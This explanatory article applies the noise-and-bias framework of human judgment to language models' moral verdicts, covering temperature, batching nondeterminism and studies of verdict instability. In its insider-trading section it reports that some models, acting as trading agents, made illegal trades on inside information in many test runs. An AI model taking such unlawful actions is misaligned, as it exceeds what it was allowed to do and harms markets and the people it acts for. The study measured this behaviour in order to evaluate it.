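# Noise and bias in the moral judgments of language models

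## What do noise and bias mean for moral judgments?

People ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whether a lie was justified or whether a friend behaved badly. Researchers also give them sets of moral dilemmas and record their verdicts, such as "acceptable" or "wrong". A model may give opposite verdicts when asked the same question in the same words a minute apart, which research on human judgment calls noise. It may also err in the same direction every time, for instance by condemning acts that deserve no condemnation, which the same research calls bias.

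The terms "noise" and "bias" became common in this sense through *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment* (2021), a book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. The arithmetic behind them goes back to Carl Friedrich Gauss in the late 1700s. The book mainly stressed that very few articles deal with noise while thousands deal with bias, although professionals are noisier than almost anyone expects. In one study of American asylum cases randomly assigned to judges, one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. When software developers estimated the completion time for the same task on two separate days, their estimates differed by 71% on average.

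*Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from the introduction to Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book, explains the difference between bias and noise with a shooting range. Each of four teams has five people, who share a rifle and fire one shot each. Team A's shots cluster on the bull's-eye. Team B shows bias, with shots clustered just as tightly but off to one side, perhaps because the gunsight is bent. Team C shows noise, with shots all over the target and the bull's-eye roughly in the middle of them. Team D has both faults. From the back of the targets, where the bull's-eye isn't visible, nobody can tell Team A from Team B, but anyone can see that C and D are noisy. An observer can therefore measure noise from several judgments of the same case, but also needs the right answer to measure bias.

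### The error equation

Statisticians combine the two faults into one figure, the mean squared error. They take each judgment's distance from the right answer, square it, and average the squares. Hai-Jew's *Book review* (2023) quotes the formula on which the book rests:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias here is the average of the errors, and noise is their standard deviation, which measures their spread around that average. Each error is the bias b plus a leftover n, and the leftovers average zero. The squared error is then b² + 2bn + n². The middle term averages to zero over all the judgments because the n's do. The average of n² is noise², so the average squared error is bias² + noise².

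Where several judges handle the same cases, noise has parts of its own. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, apply the book to cancer radiotherapy and give its second formula:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

System noise is the total variation among judges who face the same case. Sunstein (2023), in *Using Algorithms in Governance*, illustrates its parts with officials who rule on asylum and disability benefits. Level noise arises when one judge is stricter than another across all cases. Pattern noise arises when one judge is reluctant to grant benefits for depression but not for chronic pain, and a colleague shows the opposite tendency. Sunstein counts occasion noise as part of pattern noise. Occasion noise is variation in one judge's answers to the same case at different times. For example, a judge may rule more harshly when tired or cranky.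 The rest of pattern noise, which persists from day to day, is called stable pattern noise.

In this invented example, two judges each sentence the same two offenders. We assume for now that a right sentence exists for each offender. The figures are in months, with the errors in brackets.

| Offender | Right sentence | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar | 20 | 30 (+10) | 16 (−4) |
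| Fraudster | 30 | 34 (+4) | 32 (+2) |

The four errors average +3, so the court has a bias of 3 months toward harshness. The first judge's sentences average 32 months and the second's 24. Both averages are 4 months from the overall average of 28, so the level noise is 4. The first judge is also 3 months harder on the burglar and 3 months softer on the fraudster than bias and general severity would predict, while the second judge shows the reverse, so the pattern noise is 3. System noise² is 4² + 3² = 25, so system noise is 5. Mean squared error is 3² + 5² = 34. Squaring the four errors directly gives 100, 16, 16 and 4, which also average 34.

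Without the column of right sentences, the example is like the back of the target, where the shots are visible but the bullseye is not. The judges are still 14 months apart on the burglar and 2 months apart on the fraudster, so system noise is still 5. If the right sentences turned out to be 40 and 50 months, the bias would change from 3 months too harsh to 17 months too lenient, but the noise would stay the same.

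The table cannot show how much of the pattern noise is occasion noise, because each judge sentenced each offender only once. To measure occasion noise, someone would have to give the judges the same files again on another day. This is difficult with people because, according to Hai-Jew's account of the book, those who recognise a problem tend to repeat their earlier answer, partly to save effort and partly to stay consistent.

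Moral verdicts are often a plain yes or no rather than a number of months, but the equation still applies if we write "wrong" as 1 and "acceptable" as 0. Suppose the right verdict on some act is "wrong", and a judge returns it eight times in ten. The average verdict is 0.8, so the bias is −0.2 and its square is 0.04. The squared noise is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The two add up to 0.20, which is the share of verdicts that were mistaken. Our two sentencing judges could reduce the mean squared error from 34 to 9 by both giving each offender the average sentence, but there is no verdict halfway between yes and no. A judge who always gave the more common verdict would be free of noise, and would be either always right about that act or always wrong.

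### Three meanings of "bias"

Statistical bias is an average error, but the word "bias" has at least two other common uses. One is for a psychological mechanism that inclines a person to certain mistakes. Kahneman distinguishes this from average error in his conversation with Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*. Such a mechanism shifts the average if everyone shares it, because it pushes all the judgments the same way. But if it works differently in different people, it spreads their judgments apart, and Wahid and colleagues class that effect as noise.

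"Bias" also has an everyday meaning, prejudice against a social group. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein treat prejudice as a source of statistical bias, separate from noise. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a review in the *Michigan Law Review*, doubts that the two can be separated. It uses the example of caste discrimination in the United States, which only people who know how to tell someone's caste are likely to practise. A court where a few judges have this prejudice has stable pattern noise, because those judges treat certain defendants differently from how their colleagues do. The prejudice also shifts the court's average judgment, so it adds to both the bias and the noise in the equation. It is safer to call the social fault "prejudice" and reserve "bias" for the average error, whatever its cause.

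### What a moral verdict could miss

We can stipulate in a table that the right sentence is 20 months, but in real cases the right sentence is hard to find. The book separates predictive judgments, which have something like a right answer, from evaluative judgments, which rate how good or bad a thing is or settle a trade-off. Moral verdicts are evaluative. The error equation "does not apply" to evaluative judgments, as Hai-Jew quotes the book, because the idea of error depends on a true value.

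Prospect's *Signal failure* (2021), a review of the book, called this the small print. Criminal sentencing is one of the book's main examples, but it is an evaluative judgment, so the central equation seems not to cover it. The review also pointed out that squared error treats errors in either direction alike, though in life one may be much worse than the other. Underestimating the load a lift can carry wastes money, while overestimating it may kill people. Ethics has similar asymmetries, since condemning an innocent act and excusing a cruel one are not obviously equal mistakes.

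The objection is a good one, but it leaves part of the framework intact. If there is no true value, we can't add noise² to bias² and call the sum error, but we can still see that criminal sentences vary. Two similar offenders given different sentences can also still complain of unfairness, whether or not a correct sentence exists. In an interview for the University of Chicago podcast *Big Brains*, Sunstein gave unfairness as the first reason to object to noise, ahead of the consequences of mistakes.

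Going further requires deciding what a moral verdict should be measured against. Suppose Ana and Ben learn that a colleague has been taking office supplies home. Ana thinks it would be wrong to keep quiet, but Ben thinks it would be acceptable. Each has thought about it and would give the same answer next month. Is either of them mistaken?

On one view, moral questions have true answers, just as there is a true distance to the moon, so when two people give incompatible verdicts, at least one of them is mistaken. Error is distance from the truth, and the equation that divides error into bias and noise applies in full. All variation between verdicts on the same case is unwanted, both within a person and between people, because incompatible verdicts cannot all be true. But we cannot observe the moral truth directly, so measuring verdicts may not reveal bias. A society that unanimously approved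 of slavery would show no noise and have a terrible bias, which no measurement of its members' verdicts could detect. The truth may also allow more than one answer. If a dilemma has two permissible solutions, a judge who recommends one on Monday and the other on Tuesday has made no error.

Another approach is to measure each person's judgments against their own considered view, the one they would hold after thinking properly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes John Rawls's account of considered judgments, which people make when they are reasonably well informed, neither frightened nor upset, and stand to gain nothing from the answer. Rawls's method then adjusts those judgments and general principles to one another until they agree. *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a teaching handout, also excludes judgments that are "not stable over time".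 Excluding them removes occasion noise before the theorising starts.

By this measure neither Ana nor Ben is in error, because each has hit their own target. A noise audit would record the difference between them as level noise or stable pattern noise, but it is a difference of values, and there is no obvious reason to remove it. Some persistent quirks are errors, though. People may judge in steady patterns that they would disown if they saw their judgments side by side. *The outrage heuristic* (Sunstein, 2024) argues this about punishments that people set according to how outraged they feel. An unnoticed prejudice would also be a steady error of this kind.

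One criticism of the filter is that it discards judgments made in moral outrage, which the handout suggests might track gross wrongdoing better than calm ones do. If so, discarding them loses information. A considered judgment can also be badly mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that someone may have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to judge rightly and still be grossly wrong, with full confidence. Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, finds a similar problem in a theory that philosophers developed for the case where moral judgments do not describe facts. The theory treats a moral view as mistaken when it would not survive improvements in the person's thinking. This explains much ordinary moral doubt, but it cannot account for fundamental error, a conviction that would survive every such improvement and still be wrong.

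The remaining option is to let an institution choose the target. If Ana and Ben's employer has a code that requires staff to report theft, Ben's verdict is an error by that code, whatever he thinks of it on reflection. Kahneman and his co-authors designed the idea of noise for this setting. He told Nesterak that they mainly had in mind an organisation that makes decisions and wants to make them "with one voice", and that nobody should want all film reviewers to agree. In American sentencing law, for example, an act of 1984 imposed mandatory guidelines on federal judges, many of whom hated them, and in 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory. The University of Chicago podcast cites a study in which harsh judges gave sentences almost three months longer than other judges while the guidelines were binding, and the gap was about twice as large afterwards. The extra spread is noise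 relative to the guidelines, though a judge who thought the guidelines unjust would consider some of it just.

Adopting a standard is useful because it makes bias measurable. But the standard itself may be morally bad, and a verdict that follows it faithfully will still show no bias. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence* raises a related objection to defining noise as "unwanted" variation. The definition doesn't specify who must find the variation unwanted, so if some judges are lenient and others average, it is unclear why the lenient ones should count as noisy.

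Whether disagreement between people is noise depends on what their judgments are supposed to match. Variation in one person's judgments is easier to classify. Suppose Ana, tired on a Friday evening, calls silence acceptable, then returns to her usual view on Monday with no new reason. At most one of the two verdicts can match the truth, her considered view, or a code that settles the matter. This kind of variation, called occasion noise, is therefore the part of the framework that needs the least argument to apply to ethics, as long as the person did not change their mind for a reason and the case does not leave both answers open.

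People who share a moral judgment can appear to disagree because of the form in which they have to answer. In studies from the late 1990s and early 2000s that Sunstein summarises, he, Kahneman and others asked thousands of people to judge personal injury cases. On a scale from zero to six, people largely agreed about how outrageous the conduct was and how severely it deserved punishment, across income, age, race and education. When they had to express the punishment in dollars, they no longer agreed. Groups that rated the conduct a four might award $500,000, $2 million or $10 million, because the dollar scale had no top and they had no shared sense of what a given figure meant. Someone who saw only the awards would have inferred a deep moral disagreement. Some of the scatter in a set of moral verdicts can come from the form of the answer, so researchers need to check for this before attributing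 the scatter to differences in values.

### From judges to models

A language model writes its answer one word or word fragment at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next one, and the software picks one, often by a random draw weighted by those probabilities. A setting called temperature makes the draw more or less random. The verdict is the moral answer that a reader or another program finds in the finished text.

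The book's terms fit this process provisionally if a model version (a named release or dated snapshot) takes the place of the judge, and a run (one fresh request with no memory of earlier ones) takes the place of the occasion. Level noise is then the difference between versions in how many acts they call wrong. Stable pattern noise appears when one version judges lying harshly and theft leniently while another does the reverse. Occasion noise is the variation between runs of one version on the same question. The fit is open to dispute, since a run might be more like a separate person than like the same person on another day. Repeat measurement is simple, though, because a model with no memory of the first request cannot repeat its answer for the sake of consistency. The book reports that occasion noise is the smaller component of pattern noise in people, so rerunning only one version may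 measure a minor part of what makes human judges noisy.

Some of the possible targets apply to language models more easily than others. A moral truth, if there is one, is the same for every judge. If a company publishes rules for its model's conduct, researchers can use them as an institutional standard and score the model's verdicts against them. A model's own considered view is harder to make sense of, because it is unclear which of its answers, if any, counts as the one it reached after proper reflection.

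Sunstein long maintained that machines are not noisy. Sunstein (2022) wrote in *Governing by Algorithm* that "algorithms eliminate noise" and thereby prevent unequal treatment and reduce errors. In 2023 Sunstein explained that algorithms "give the same answer every time, so they cannot be noisy", though they may well be biased. Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *In Praise of Computation*, still listed freedom from noise as one reason algorithms outperform experts.

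The claim makes sense for the programs Sunstein was discussing. The Blog of the APA's *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023) describes one by Kleinberg and colleagues that predicts whether a defendant will flee before trial, using information such as prior criminal history and the current offence. Such a program is a fixed formula, so it gives the same record the same score every time. A language model also uses a fixed formula to turn a text into probabilities, but it then draws its answer at random according to those probabilities. If they are 80% for "wrong" and 20% for "acceptable", about two runs in ten will end in "acceptable" even though neither the case nor the model has changed, which is occasion noise. Mills (2023), in *The Misuse of Algorithms in Society*, had already challenged Sunstein by pointing to non-deterministic systems and to errors in the measurements that algorithms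 take as input.

The *Michigan Law Review* piece raises a different objection. Systems that learn from examples also learn the noise in them, and training involves chance, so two trainings on the same data can produce different models. Each finished model could still be called noiseless because it gives the same answer to the same input. But the reviewer argues that the noise in the human data may then have become a steady bias, which would undermine the book's assumption that noise and bias contribute independently to error.

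Switching off the random draw restores the fixed formula, at least on paper, but *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) gives reason to doubt that this rescues Sunstein's claim. The experiment used language models as judges that had to choose one of two options or neither, and the locally run models always took the most likely continuation. The researchers then made superficial changes to the text, such as adding conversational particles from several varieties of English. A Llama model changed its decision in about 12% of cases under that treatment. GPT, among the most robust of the judges, changed about 2% of its decisions under any single type of alteration. A court or a user wants the same answer to the same case however it is worded, and a fixed formula guarantees the same answer only when the text is identical.

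## Why does a model give different verdicts to the same question?

A model can give different verdicts on identical text. Most of this variation comes from the random draw, but some remains after a user turns the draw off, because the computers that run the model do not always compute exactly the same numbers.

### From scores to a verdict

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on variation in AI systems, go through the steps. The model takes the text so far and computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a vocabulary usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The scores can be negative and have no fixed total, so a formula called the softmax turns them into probabilities:

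probability of token i = e^(sᵢ/T) / [e^(s₁/T) + e^(s₂/T) + … + e^(s_K/T)]

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, K is the size of the vocabulary, and T is the temperature. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities sum to 1. The software then generates a number between 0 and 1 to choose a token. If "wrong" has a probability of 0.60 and "acceptable" has 0.40, any number below 0.60 selects "wrong" and any other selects "acceptable". The software adds the chosen token to the text, and the model scores the whole vocabulary again for the next position.

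Suppose a model must answer a moral question with either "wrong" or "acceptable", and "wrong" scores 0.405 higher. Only the gap matters, because adding the same amount to both scores leaves the probabilities unchanged. At a temperature T of 1, the odds of "wrong" are e^0.405, or about 1.5 to 1, which is a probability of 0.60. Setting T to 0.5 doubles the gap, which squares the odds to 2.25 to 1 and raises the probability to 0.69. At T = 0.1, the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. If p is the probability of "wrong", two independent runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), since either run could be the one that answers "wrong".

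| Temperature | Probability of "wrong" | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| approaching 0 | 1 | 0 |

The formula is undefined at T = 0 because it would divide by zero. Software that offers this setting usually skips the draw and picks the token with the highest score, a method called greedy decoding.

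Lowering the temperature reduces occasion noise by moving the average verdict toward the side the model already favours. If "wrong" again counts as 1 and "acceptable" as 0, and the act is in fact acceptable, then at T = 1 the squared bias is 0.36 and the squared noise is 0.24, so 60% of verdicts are mistaken. At T = 0.1 the squared bias is 0.97 and the squared noise is 0.02, and 98% are mistaken. If the act is in fact wrong, the same change reduces the mistakes from 40% to 2%. With a one-word answer, changing the temperature cannot change which verdict is more common, so it cannot correct a lean.

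A model's lean toward one verdict may also have little to do with the case. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) gave ten models moral dilemmas in matched versions, where "no" meant approval in some and disapproval in others. With its reasoning mode off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favored the word "no", whichever verdict it expressed. Lowering the temperature would amplify this bias along with every other preference in the model's scores.

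The formula predicts how much a model's moral answers vary when the answer comes first. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) had models play 100 different characters and answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, beginning each reply with a rating from 0 to 5. For five OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, they used the probabilities of the six digits to calculate how widely ratings should spread at each temperature. To check this, they asked the smallest models each question 50 times at temperatures of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, and the spread agreed well with the calculated curves.

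Two models at the same temperature can still differ greatly in noise, because the gaps between their scores differ. Costa and colleagues compared 15 models at T = 0.1 by the average standard deviation of their repeated ratings, which was about 0.01 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 0.3 for DeepSeek V3 and Grok 4.

### When the model reasons first

Many models write out some reasoning before they reach a verdict. The model samples each token of that reasoning, and the scores for later tokens depend on the ones already drawn. The temperature therefore affects both which considerations appear and which verdict follows from them, so the simple rescaling in the table no longer holds.

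Suppose a model starts its answer in one of two ways. At temperature T = 1, it first mentions a broken promise in 55% of runs, and 60% of those runs end with the verdict "wrong". In the other 45%, it first mentions that nobody was hurt, and only 10% of those runs end with "wrong". The overall share of "wrong" is 0.55 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.10 = 37.5%, so the usual verdict is "acceptable". At T = 0, the model always starts with the promise, because that opening is slightly more likely, and then always concludes "wrong". If we treat the opening as a single choice, the share of "wrong" is 42% at T = 0.5 and 87% at T = 0.1.

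Here, lowering the temperature to 0 reversed the model's usual verdict. Greedy decoding picks the most likely next token, which does not always lead to the most likely verdict. Anyone who wants to know the model's typical view of the promise has to choose between the majority verdict from many runs at T = 1 and the single, opposite answer at T = 0.

Models sometimes change their verdicts when they reason. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models about 100 moral scenarios, running each scenario three times with reasoning off (or at the lowest setting, for Gemini) and three times with it on. The majority verdict changed on 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5-397B. The amount of reasoning doesn't fully explain these differences. Gemini used an average of 532 reasoning tokens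 per answer and GPT-5.5 only 84, yet GPT-5.5 changed more verdicts. Some of the changes may be ordinary noise, since a majority of three runs can easily shift by chance.

Users often cannot turn down the temperature of a reasoning model. When Madur ran the experiment in April 2026, Anthropic's extended-thinking service did not allow a temperature of zero. OpenAI had fixed the temperature of o1, an earlier reasoning model, at 1.

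### A test with insider trading

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, measured how temperature affects a model's decision to break the law. Seven models each acted as a trading agent that could trade illegally on inside information. The researchers ran the scenario 300 times for each model at each temperature from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1, and counted the illegal trades.

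Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B almost never traded illegally at any temperature. Mistral Small 3.2 did so in 59% to 76% of runs, slightly less often as the temperature rose. Qwen3 235B's rate of illegal trading rose from 1.7% at T = 0 to about 30% at T = 0.7 and above. DeepSeek V3.1's rate changed the most, rising from 5.3% at T = 0 to 53.3% at T = 0.6 before falling again. Testing DeepSeek only at T = 0 would have wrongly suggested that it rarely broke the law.

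DeepSeek's results don't fit the one-word formula. Under that formula, raising the temperature always makes the less favoured option more common, with its share approaching 50%. A likely reason for the mismatch is that the trade comes inside a longer reply, where earlier words affect later ones.

Libert and colleagues also repeated the 300-run measurement six times at a fixed temperature. The results differed by 3 to 10 points, and lowering the temperature didn't reduce the differences. The researchers saw this as evidence against the common belief that T = 0 makes a test reproducible, but most of the variation could be ordinary sampling error. If a model makes the trade with a constant probability p, the standard error of the rate measured in N runs is √(p(1 − p)/N). For 300 runs, the standard error is 2.9 points when p is 50% and 1.3 points when p is 5%.

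The highest and lowest of six such measurements will differ by about 2.5 standard errors on average, which is about 7 points if the underlying rate is 50% and 3 points if it is 5%. At a rate of 50%, a difference of at least 10 points would occur by chance more than one time in ten. If the reported figures are differences between the highest and lowest results, a model whose underlying rate never changed could have produced nearly all of them. Sampling error can't explain the 48-point difference between temperatures, which has a standard error of only about 3 points.

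The 5.3% figure is itself better evidence against reproducibility. If greedy decoding always gave the same output, 300 identical requests at T = 0 would produce either no illegal trades or 300, but DeepSeek made about 16.

Temperature matters much less for averages over many questions. *GYROval* (2026) scored eleven models on cultural values and found no significant difference between T = 0 and the temperatures their makers recommend. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B express preferences among 15 countries. Lowering the temperature from 1 shifted countries by an average of at most about half a place in the ranking, with the largest shift at T = 0. The formula roughly predicts this, because temperature doesn't change the order of the options at any one step. When a lower temperature pushes some answers up and others down, the changes also partly cancel in the average, so a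 stable average is weak evidence that any single verdict is stable.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

The 16 illegal trades at T = 0 need another explanation, and the usual one begins with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision. In bfloat16, a format that many models use, the numbers just above 1 are about 0.008 apart, and the computer rounds anything in between. As a result, the order of addition can change a total. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is enough to round the total up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1 after rounding, and adding 0.0027 to that also gives 1.

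Rounding would not cause variation if the computer always added the numbers in the same order. Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, concluded in September 2025 that the varying load on the server is mostly responsible for the variation (quoted in Willison, 2025). A server processes several users' requests together, in a batch, to save time. The batch size depends on how many people are using the service, and the software may add numbers in a different order for a different batch size. The same question can therefore get slightly different scores at busy and quiet times. Another common theory is that the order changes because many calculations run in parallel and finish at unpredictable times, but the researchers argued that this is not the main cause.

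Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, isolated the effect of batching in a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They ran a set of texts one at a time, twice, and then in batches of 32. The top choices were identical in both rounds of single runs, but batching changed the top choice at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%). All 62 changes occurred where the two best tokens had scores within 0.05 of each other. If those tokens were the only options, their probabilities would be no further apart than about 51% and 49%.

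The effect of batching depended heavily on numerical precision. In a separate comparison of number formats, batching changed 320 choices in bfloat16, 45 in the more precise float16, and none in float32, which is more precise still. The effect also depended on the length of the text. At 512 tokens, batching in bfloat16 had no effect at any batch size. At 384 tokens, it had no effect in batches of 32 but slightly shifted the scores at more than half of the steps in batches of 8 or 16. A researcher who tested only at 512 tokens could therefore miss the problem.

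In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) looked at the probabilities instead of the chosen tokens. They ran questions on four models 50 times each, in batches with other randomly chosen questions. The probabilities varied noticeably when they were between about 0.2 and 0.8, but very little when they were close to 0 or 1. The scores that the softmax converts into probabilities varied by similar amounts everywhere, so the difference comes from the softmax. With two options, a small change in the gap between the scores changes the probability p by about p(1 − p) times as much. A change of 0.1 in the gap moves a probability of 0.50 by 2.5 percentage points and a probability of 0.99 by 0.1 of a percentage point.

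These shifts matter little when the temperature is high. If the probability of "wrong" moves from 0.60 to 0.62 at T = 1, the chance that two runs disagree falls from 0.48 to 0.47. At T = 0, the shifts have no effect unless they reverse the order of the top two tokens. This is unlikely for our one-word verdict, whose top two scores are 0.405 apart. In the bfloat16 test by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 99.9% of the changes in the gap were no larger than 0.375.

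Long answers are more likely to change because they contain more tokens, and when the model's top two choices for any token score almost equally, a switch between them can change the rest of the text. If each token independently had a 0.19% chance of changing, an answer of 365 tokens would have about a 50% chance of changing somewhere. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found a difference in 53.8% of answers to school mathematics problems when they compared single runs with batches of 32. Training the model to widen the gap between its top two scores reduced this to 38.1% but made the model slightly less accurate.

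Yuan and colleagues give an example of such a near tie. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers diverged from there. They used greedy decoding throughout but tried twelve combinations of batch size and the type and number of processors. Across the twelve, the accuracy of a small DeepSeek reasoning model on a competition mathematics test had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not write long reasoning, it was under 2 points. With float32 arithmetic, the variation was close to zero for both models.

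Batch size doesn't always change the answer. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one question on Qwen3-8B by itself and in four kinds of batch, and only the batch of eight gave a different answer, starting at the 58th token. Answers can also diverge because servers often store and reuse their calculations for text they have already processed. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studied this effect by sending every request alone, which rules out the influence of other users.

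People who run a model on their own machines can prevent most of this variation by using float32, which needs about twice the memory and computation, or special routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Customers of a commercial service usually can't do either. Some services let them fix the seed, the starting point for the random draws, but Hydari and Iqbal point out that this does not remove differences in the scores.

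### Five hundred hard legal questions

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) measured how often commercial models change their verdicts at T = 0. The researchers took 500 cases from American federal appeals courts in which one judge had dissented. They used OpenAI's o1 to summarise the facts of each case and the best arguments for each side, and to change the names so that models would not recognise the case. They then asked three models to think step by step and decide which side should win. They asked each model each question 20 times in the same words, and called a model unstable on a question if its answers were not all the same.

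Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. All three models have since been replaced. The researchers also tried o1 on 50 of the questions. Although its temperature was fixed at 1, it was unstable on only 28% of them, and the difference from GPT-4o was probably not due to chance. A model run at a lower temperature is therefore not necessarily more consistent than a different model run at a higher one.

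A question counts as "unstable" if even one of 20 answers differs from the rest. If a model answers 19 times for one side and once for the other, two of those answers picked at random will disagree only 10% of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini had disproportionately many questions with nearly unanimous answers like this. The 43% for GPT-4o is therefore much higher than the chance of getting different verdicts by asking it one of the questions twice.

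A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed in the weight they gave to the competing interests. In a case about commercial speech, for example, the legal question was whether a restriction went further than necessary, and the models answered yes in some runs and no in others. This would be consistent with small differences early in the reasoning leading to different arguments, but the companies do not reveal enough about their systems for outsiders to confirm the cause.

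The questions with unstable verdicts mostly differed from model to model. All three models were unstable on 24 of the 500 questions, compared with the 11 or 12 we would expect if their instability were unrelated. The difficulty of a case therefore explains only some of the noise, and a question that gets varying answers from one model may get the same answer every time from another.

The more consistent models also did not agree with the courts much more often. Claude agreed with the court's decision 53% of the time and GPT-4o 54%, although GPT-4o was unstable on four times as many questions as Claude. Gemini agreed 46% of the time. The court's decision is a weak institutional standard, since the judges themselves had disagreed.

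Madur's newer experiment tested five models on 100 moral scenarios, with three runs for each model and reasoning mode. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B ran at T = 0, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 ran at their default temperatures. Depending on the model and reasoning mode, the three runs disagreed on between 0 and 7 scenarios, and some disagreed even at T = 0. These rates are much lower than those for the legal questions, but the newer models are not necessarily more consistent. All five models agreed on 79 of Madur's scenarios when they answered without extended reasoning, whereas every legal question had divided a panel of judges. Three runs also miss most rare changes. If a model gives its less common verdict one time in 20, that verdict has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 20 runs but only a 14% chance in three.

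## How much do moral verdicts change between runs and wordings?

On the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, people describe a conflict they were involved in and ask strangers who was in the wrong. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) measured how often four models changed their verdicts on 2,939 posts from early 2025. The models, all since replaced, were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, run at a temperature of 0.4. Each model had to pick one of five answers: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, both are, nobody is, or the post leaves out something important.

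### Asking the same question again

The researchers first gave each model every post three times with the same wording. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times on 96.1% of posts, Claude on 93.8%, Qwen on 90.2% and DeepSeek on 86.6%.

Three runs are too few to show how evenly a model's verdicts are split. For 200 of the posts, the researchers therefore collected 15 runs per model and calculated the normalized entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread:

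normalized entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₅ log p₅) / log 5

Here p₁ to p₅ are the shares of the runs that gave each of the five answers, and an answer that never appears adds nothing. Fifteen identical answers give an entropy of 0. Dividing by log 5 makes the maximum 1, reached when each of the five answers appears three times. A 14–1 split gives 0.15, a 12–3 split gives 0.31, and an 8–7 split gives 0.43. A model that splits its runs almost evenly between two answers therefore scores well below 1.

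The averages were 0.043 for GPT-4.1, 0.055 for Claude, 0.093 for Qwen and 0.157 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's average is about what would result if one run in 15 dissented on every post, although the runs disagreed more on some posts than on others.

Newer models look less consistent when they have to give a rating. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on a story about two patients who need the same kidney, one of whom has a harmful habit such as smoking or heavy drinking. Seven of the models ran both with and without reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. Each configuration responded to every version of the story ten times at a temperature of 1. The median configuration gave its own most common rating between 63% and 84% of the time, depending on the question.

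Both ends of that range come from nearly the same question, which asked whether the patient was responsible for the habit. Models repeated their most common rating 84% of the time on a five-point scale and 63% of the time on a seven-point scale. The stories also differed somewhat, but a finer scale leaves more room for small differences, and even a move from "agree" to "somewhat agree" counts as a change here. When the same models had to choose who should get the kidney, most configurations answered "decide randomly" nearly every time. A model's choices can be more consistent than its ratings, so a consistency figure means little unless the reader knows which kind of answer was measured.

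### Rewording the story

van Nuenen and Sachdeva also had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, write altered versions of each post. Two people checked 100 of these and agreed that every one kept the core conflict, though one of them noticed unintended changes in 19 versions and the other in 8. The researchers then computed flip rates. A flip rate is the share of cases in which the verdict changes between two conditions, here the original post and an altered one.

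The smallest edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts. They removed a background sentence, changed an irrelevant detail or added a remark about something like the weather. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva regarded these flips as mostly ordinary noise, because the three identical runs had disagreed on 4% to 13% of posts, depending on the model.

But the noise figure counts a post if any of its three runs disagreed, while the flip rate compares one run on the altered text with the majority of three runs on the original. Suppose a model gives one of two verdicts with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. Three runs will disagree with probability 3p(1 − p). A fourth run on the unchanged text will differ from the majority of the first three with probability p(1 − p)[1 + 4p(1 − p)], which is between one third and two thirds of the probability that three runs disagree. The third column of the table uses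 this range to estimate how many flips would occur if the model were run again on the original post.

| Model | Three runs disagreed | Flips expected from a rerun | Flips after minor edits | Flips after retelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
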